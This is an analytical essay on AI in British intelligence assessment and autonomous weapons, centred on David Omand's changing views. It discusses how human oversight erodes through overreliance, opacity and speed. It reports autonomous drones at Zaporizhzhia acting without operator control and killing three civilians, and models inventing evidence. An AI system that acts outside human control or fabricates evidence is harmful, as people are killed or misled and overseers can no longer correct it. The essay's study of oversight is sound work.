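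Human sources are also becoming harder to recruit and run. An officer or agent in a hostile country leaves data at every step, and the other side's systems can flag anything unusual. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer writing in the agency's journal, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that human intelligence still matters, but notes that some people think AI and other new technology threaten the whole enterprise. Both views could be right, because agencies may find that nothing replaces a good source but that it is nearly impossible to keep one safe.

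### How Omand's view of machine analysis changed

Omand saw machine learning as a way to find clues, and left explaining them to analysts. In 2020 he told Thought Economics that it could select a manageable set of clues, which people might then have to check by "old fashioned shoe leather detection". In his Engelsberg Ideas primer of about 2023, he wrote that the systems then scanning satellite images were not "thinking" like humans. His May 2024 interview with Technology and Security also covered the need for analysts who can see several possible explanations of the same data.

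Omand's 2025 essay on intelligence failure extends generative AI's role to proposing rival explanations, which is part of what he had called the hardest bit of the analyst's art. Yet in the same essay he repeats his older claim that data get their meaning from the analyst. The two ideas are compatible if the machine proposes explanations and a person decides between them. Taken literally, though, the older claim no longer works, because a model that explains a troop movement has given the data a meaning before any analyst reads the answer. Omand would do better to drop that claim and rely on his rule about evidence, which applies to an explanation whoever or whatever thought of it.

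This division of labour also changes how much a model's inventions matter. If a model suggests a far-fetched motive for Sadat, the analyst loses a few minutes and may gain an explanation that was missing from the table. But invented evidence corrupts the test of those explanations. If a model made up the video in the bottle case, the court would move from 50% to 86% because of a video that didn't exist. Agencies can therefore let a model speculate freely about explanations as long as analysts can trace every piece of evidence to its original source.

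### The case for giving machines more of the work

Tony Blair, who was prime minister when Omand was Security and Intelligence Co-ordinator, wants governments to go further and embrace AI to help with policy decisions too, Harding (2026) reported in September in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*. Blair argues that politicians who fail to adapt face a "profound and compounding disadvantage". This disadvantage could compound through speed, for example. If one country's analysts can test ten explanations in a morning and its rival's need a week, the first country can move on to its next question sooner, and the gap grows with each round.

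Some of the best support for this comes from Omand himself, who told Janes that Britain and the United States had probably over-invested in collection compared with analysis, and still relied on quite a narrow base of analysts. AI could widen that base much faster than recruitment. On policy, Omand disagrees with Blair, or would at least need persuading. He cites Hume's law, the principle that facts alone cannot settle what anyone ought to do, and leaves that question to politicians. Estimating the likely results of three sanctions packages is a factual task, but a model that recommends one of them also has to put a value on those results.

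Agencies probably already use AI for some interpretation. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, lists summarising, translating and finding key information among the likely uses in Britain, along with sentiment analysis and profiling. The last two go beyond sifting, because labelling a message as hostile, for example, requires a judgement about what its author meant.

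How widely agencies use AI does not show how well it does this work, and old cases are a poor test. A model asked about Egypt's mobilisation in 1973 was almost certainly trained on accounts of how the war began. A fairer test would give analysts and models the same files on events still in progress, record their probabilities and score them later. The test would need many cases. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes roughly 300 yes-or-no questions for each if they answer separate sets.

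Good forecasts could still come from patterns alone, so the test should also include questions in which one fact is changed, to check whether the explanation changes with it. If the file on the young man were changed to show that his recycling bin was locked indoors all evening, the mob story should no longer hold, and the probability that he threw the bottle should rise sharply. If the system gives the same answer, it was not using the explanation it offered. Human analysts should take the same test, and some would fail it. Even a good result would leave some doubt about surprise attacks, because there are far too few of them to fill a 300-question test.

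## Opaque tools, overreliance and who is accountable

An analyst often cannot tell how a machine produced a summary or a rival explanation. An opaque tool like this may still be accurate, and the analyst may still use it sensibly. Opacity, error and overreliance are separate problems with different remedies.

In January 2024, 16 senior British officials took part in an election security exercise built around the output of an imaginary machine-learning classifier. Hughes, Carter and colleagues report in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) that every participant was uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret. The problem was opacity, since the classifier's verdict might have been right and the officials certainly didn't trust it too much.

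In the drone strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, AI guided a group of Russian drones towards fuel canisters near a petrol station, and the operators had no control over the drones. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter, according to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026).

Overreliance is a human failing, and the usual example is Lavender, a system that listed people for Israel to strike in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* cites +972 Magazine's finding that officers came to spend only a few seconds approving each name. Officers who check names that quickly are trusting the system almost completely, whether or not it is accurate.

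Testing can reveal errors, but making a tool less opaque may worsen overreliance. One official told Hughes and colleagues that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and neglect other sources.

### What Omand has said about opacity and overreliance

In his essays and interviews, Omand has said little directly about opaque tools or overreliance. His warnings about invented facts and unrepresentative training data concern error. His closest remark on overreliance is a warning that institutions may become "better at counting examples" of human behaviour than at explaining it, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes in a discussion of digital targeting. That remark is about what institutions value, so applying it to an analyst who trusts a language model is an inference. The fifth lesson of *How Spies Think*, that our own demons are most likely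 to mislead us, supports this inference, because analysts are presumably least likely to check an output that confirms what they already believe.

Omand told Janes that designers must consider privacy and the Human Rights Act from the moment they start thinking about a system, with safeguards "built in all the way through, and audit trails". He saw this as one of the differences between British and Chinese use of bulk data.

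Omand was talking about surveillance, where an audit trail mainly has to show who searched for what, and why. A trail for an assessment would need to record more, including the model version, the question, the documents the model processed, its answer and what the analyst changed. Nobody can reconstruct most of this afterwards, which is a good reason to build in the trail from the start. A trail could also reveal some overreliance, such as an analyst accepting 200 summaries in a row without opening a source, but not whether an analyst who did open the source thought about it.

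### How officials treat intelligence from a machine

The election exercise was part of an Alan Turing Institute study that GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned. Omand gave feedback on a draft, but the findings are the four authors' own. Over seven months they reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, and ran the exercise.

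The officials in the exercise examined the classifier's output much more closely than they would ordinary intelligence. They trusted AI more to spot an event than to determine its cause, which resembles Omand's older view of what machines do well. They would have used the output to start an investigation, but not as the only ground for high-stakes action. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and parts of it excluded the others. One participant admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they lacked the confidence to decide.

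If anything, these officials relied on the machine too little. This is only mildly reassuring, because they knew a machine was involved and researchers were watching, and they had an expert in the room to answer questions. A minister reading a finished assessment may have no expert to ask. The people Hughes and colleagues interviewed generally thought that, in most assessments, analysts need only disclose that they used AI.

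Hughes and colleagues also suggest that officials may demand less assurance as they get used to AI. But familiarity is not evidence of accuracy, and their study cites research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from their training data.

The study makes the analyst responsible for judging the model. The analyst would summarise technical measures such as error rates as accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one confidence rating, which would help determine the wording of the assessment. A single rating is convenient for a busy minister, but it can hide large differences in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on routine questions, which make up 85% of its work, and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is about 90%, yet in a new kind of crisis it would be right only half the time. Hughes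 and colleagues recommend making technical details available on request. An annex listing accuracy by type of question would solve this problem, but only for readers who requested it.

The obvious remedy for overreliance is to have people check the machine, but careless checking can do harm. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. An analyst who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. One who catches half the tool's errors, and never overturns a correct answer, will reach 95%. But if the same analyst also overturns one correct answer in ten, the figure falls to 86%, which is worse than not checking at all. Checking helps only when

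(1 − a) × c > a × s

where a is the tool's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the analyst catches, and s is the share of its correct answers that the analyst spoils. With a 90% accurate tool, c has to be more than nine times s. With a 99% accurate tool, it has to be more than 99 times s. Agencies could measure both shares by slipping known errors into analysts' ordinary work. As tools improve, they should concentrate checks on questions where the analyst knows something the tool does not.

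### The drone commission and Omand's change of mind

Omand's fullest account of who is accountable for a machine's decision concerns weapons. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones whose members included academics, former military officers and people from the defence industry. The University of Birmingham, which set it up, says the commission believed it would be impossible to develop autonomous weapons that met the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. CNAS's *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014) lists further objections. The commission doubted that such weapons could judge proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, and feared that they would behave in unintended ways in unexpected situations. It also thought that without human control it would be difficult, if not impossible, to hold anyone accountable for war crimes.

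The commission otherwise favoured drones. The campaign group Drone Wars UK disagreed, but acknowledged in *An inital response to the report of the Birmingham Policy Commission* (2014) that the commission had argued strongly against autonomous weapons and wanted Britain to seek a ban.

In June 2026 Omand said he had changed his mind. In the version of his talk that Engelsberg Ideas published, he says the earlier conclusion was reached "with the state of machine learning in 2014". The university's summary does not include that limit, and CNAS reports that the commission spoke of the foreseeable future. Better machine learning answers only some of the old objections. It may help a weapon tell a farmer from a soldier, but Omand needs a separate argument about who is accountable if the weapon gets this wrong.

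A human in the loop makes each decision, as a soldier does when choosing to fire. Omand thinks hypersonic missiles, jamming and drone swarms increasingly leave no time for this, so the human has to be on the loop instead, setting limits beforehand, supervising the system and stepping in if something goes wrong. The system then has to address the questions a human would have asked: whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence behind it is, how many civilians might die and whether the attack could wait.

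Omand regards these as trade-offs between competing values. Commanders can weight each consideration by its relative moral importance, and a trained system can apply and log those weights. Omand holds "the commander who set the weights" accountable when the system makes a mistake. He expects it to make fewer errors than humans do under fire, but gives no figures.

### Whether speed leaves no choice

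Omand's best example is a warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to respond to a drone swarm. The ship is defending itself, mostly against machines, in a place with few civilians. He accepts that a crowded city is much harder. The need for speed is also a weaker excuse there, because an attacker can often choose when to strike, with exceptions such as a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

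Omand says humans are leaving the loop "not because anyone has chosen this". But the British Army has made speed an aim. In May 2025 it tested Asgard, an AI-enabled targeting network, in Estonia. According to Drone Wars UK's *Lucky Dip*, the head of the Army said that a process that might once have taken hours or even days now took seconds or minutes. Asgard still had a human in the loop, but officials suggested that this could change. When Omand spoke, ministers were considering the wider question of human involvement in strikes. The day before his talk, *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quoted a *Financial Times* report that some officials wanted such involvement to be optional.

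Chris Cole's group, Drone Wars UK, criticised such systems in 2025, before Omand's talk. Its main objection was that speeding up targeting erodes oversight until people merely rubber-stamp what the machine produces. Responsible Statecraft similarly argues that people cannot verify the more than a thousand targets that US Central Command claimed in 24 hours during the American war with Iran. Whether they can depends on how many people are checking. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each.

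Omand could accept Cole's objection and use it to support his own case. If a person in the loop has only a few seconds, it may be more honest to admit that the machine is deciding, and to have commanders think hard about its limits beforehand. I find this the most persuasive part of his case, but it requires the limits to control what the machine does.

Supervision is also easily disrupted. Omand gives jamming as a reason to let weapons act alone, but jamming also stops a supervisor from intervening. Once the Zaporizhzhia drones had left, their operators could neither approve their actions nor intervene. In such cases, human control depends entirely on the limits set before launch.

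### Whether stated weights control a trained system

A commander can read a short list of moral weights, but nobody can work out a neural network's behaviour just by reading its parameters.

Under a hypothetical rule, a system may strike only if a target's military value exceeds the expected number of civilian deaths multiplied by a moral weight on civilian life. The target's value is 6 and the commander has set the weight at 10. A neural network estimates 0.2 deaths from the camera feed, so the weighted harm is 2 and the system strikes. A better estimate would have been 2 deaths, which would have raised the weighted harm to 20 and prevented the strike. Doubling the weight would not have prevented it, because the weighted harm would have risen only to 4. The commander's values were clear and the system applied them correctly, but it struck because the network underestimated the deaths.

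Omand also speaks of moral reasoning that humans have "encoded in advance" through training, which is a different design. The weights would guide the training, and the finished network might follow them only approximately, especially in situations unlike those in its training. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor who gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee, said that problems of predictability are intrinsic to the technology and that better knowledge of the systems will not remove them.

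Testing can still establish an upper limit on the risk. If a system makes no wrongful strikes in 3,000 independent trials, its true rate of wrongful strikes is probably below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Even so, a commander would do better to sign off on a system based on its measured error rate under stated conditions than on a list of weights alone.

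An explicit moral weight can still be inhumane. According to Responsible Statecraft, Israeli officers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative that Lavender flagged. Omand could fairly reply that a number lets critics say exactly what they object to. But Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, which draws on work with the ethicist Neil Renic, warns that technological processes can come to replace moral reasoning, and a permitted ratio may encourage officers to stop asking whether a particular attack is right.

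### What a log can show

In the invented strike, a log would record the value of 6, the weight of 10 and the estimate of 0.2. It would show where the calculation went wrong, but not why the network's estimate of the danger to civilians was so low. Investigators could learn more by running the same software on the same images with one detail changed, such as removing a pram from the doorway. They cannot test a soldier's memory of three seconds under fire this way, so Omand is right that machines could make some decisions easier to investigate.

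The investigators would need the original sensor data, the exact version of the software and the weights. An attack drone destroys whatever it carries when it explodes, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy first. They would also need to know what the strike did. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the weights are producing the results commanders intended.

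### Whether the commander can answer for everything

Omand's answer works best when the commander's own instruction is at fault. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets, as the Zaporizhzhia drones did, probably amounts to a war crime. Whoever approved that rule should answer for it. Omand's answer fits the miscalculated flight path less well, because no moral weight caused that error.

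| Fault | Who was best placed to prevent it | What a log of weights would show |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow attacks on civilian objects | The commander who approved them | The faulty rule |
| Analysts wrongly identify a house as a headquarters | The agency that supplied the identification | That the system received it, but not why analysts believed it |
| The network mistakes a civilian for a soldier | The developers, and whoever accepted the test results | The wrong estimate, but not its cause |
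| The drone misjudges its path | The developers and testers | Probably nothing useful |

The wrongly identified house is the hardest case for Omand, given his background. Under the law of war, commanders are generally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If an agency reports with high confidence that a house is a headquarters, a commander who relies on that report may have done nothing wrong. The commander can still explain the decision and help to put things right, but blaming the commander alone would give the agency little reason to improve.

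Tracing the mistake may also be difficult. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a description of Britain's digital targeting web, in which AI manages data from satellites, phones and databases and helps to rank targets. An identification might then not come from any one person or system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would help because reviewers would have to examine the intelligence fed into the software as well as the drone that carries out the strike.

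Omand argues that a commander cannot pass responsibility to a machine, because machines are not moral agents "in any philosophically robust sense". He speaks more loosely elsewhere, asking for systems that can "reason morally", but his argument requires only that machines reliably follow human values.

### The alternative of a treaty

Omand's last reason for accepting such weapons is that Russia and China are already fielding them and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty to ban them. He had been more hopeful in 2014. His *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more* called for a clear British diplomatic position against developing autonomous weapons. That November he joined parliamentarians in Article 36's *Open letter to Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond* (2014), which applauded Britain's support for further UN talks.

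Twelve years of talks without a binding agreement support his pessimism. But Britain is partly responsible. In 2025 it still opposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to Drone Wars UK. States also have options between a total ban and no ban. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) says most of the literature favours close human supervision, and cites two Ministry of Defence scientists who want systems to require human input at specific steps in targeting. States could allow a warship to defend itself automatically and still require a person to approve attacks in cities.

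Ukraine has used such weapons too. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He calls for new laws, arguing that those written for human decisions do not fit these weapons. Omand thinks the existing principles of necessity and proportionality are enough. Both could be partly right, because the principles may be sound while the rules for proving who broke them are inadequate.

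### What carries over to intelligence assessments

Omand has not applied his scheme of moral weights to intelligence assessments, and much of it would not transfer. Analysts usually have hours or weeks to prepare an assessment for ministers, so a person can stay in the loop and check the sources. Analysts also have no agreed list of weights like the one Omand draws from the laws of war. They are supposed to say what is likely and leave value judgements to ministers.

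Values still affect the decision about when to warn. If ministers think that missing an invasion would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should want a warning whenever the probability is above 10%. A developer who sets the software to alert analysts only above 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, which is a choice that belongs to ministers. Omand's idea is useful here, as ministers could set the threshold, have the system log it, and answer for it if it proved too high. Analysts would remain responsible for the probability, as Hughes and colleagues recommend.

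The extra time disappears once an assessment feeds a weapon. An analyst may spend a week deciding that a house is a headquarters. A month later, after a family has moved in, a drone may act on that judgement in a second. The agency should therefore give every identification it supplies a date, a confidence level and an expiry time, and the weapon should not act on any that has expired.
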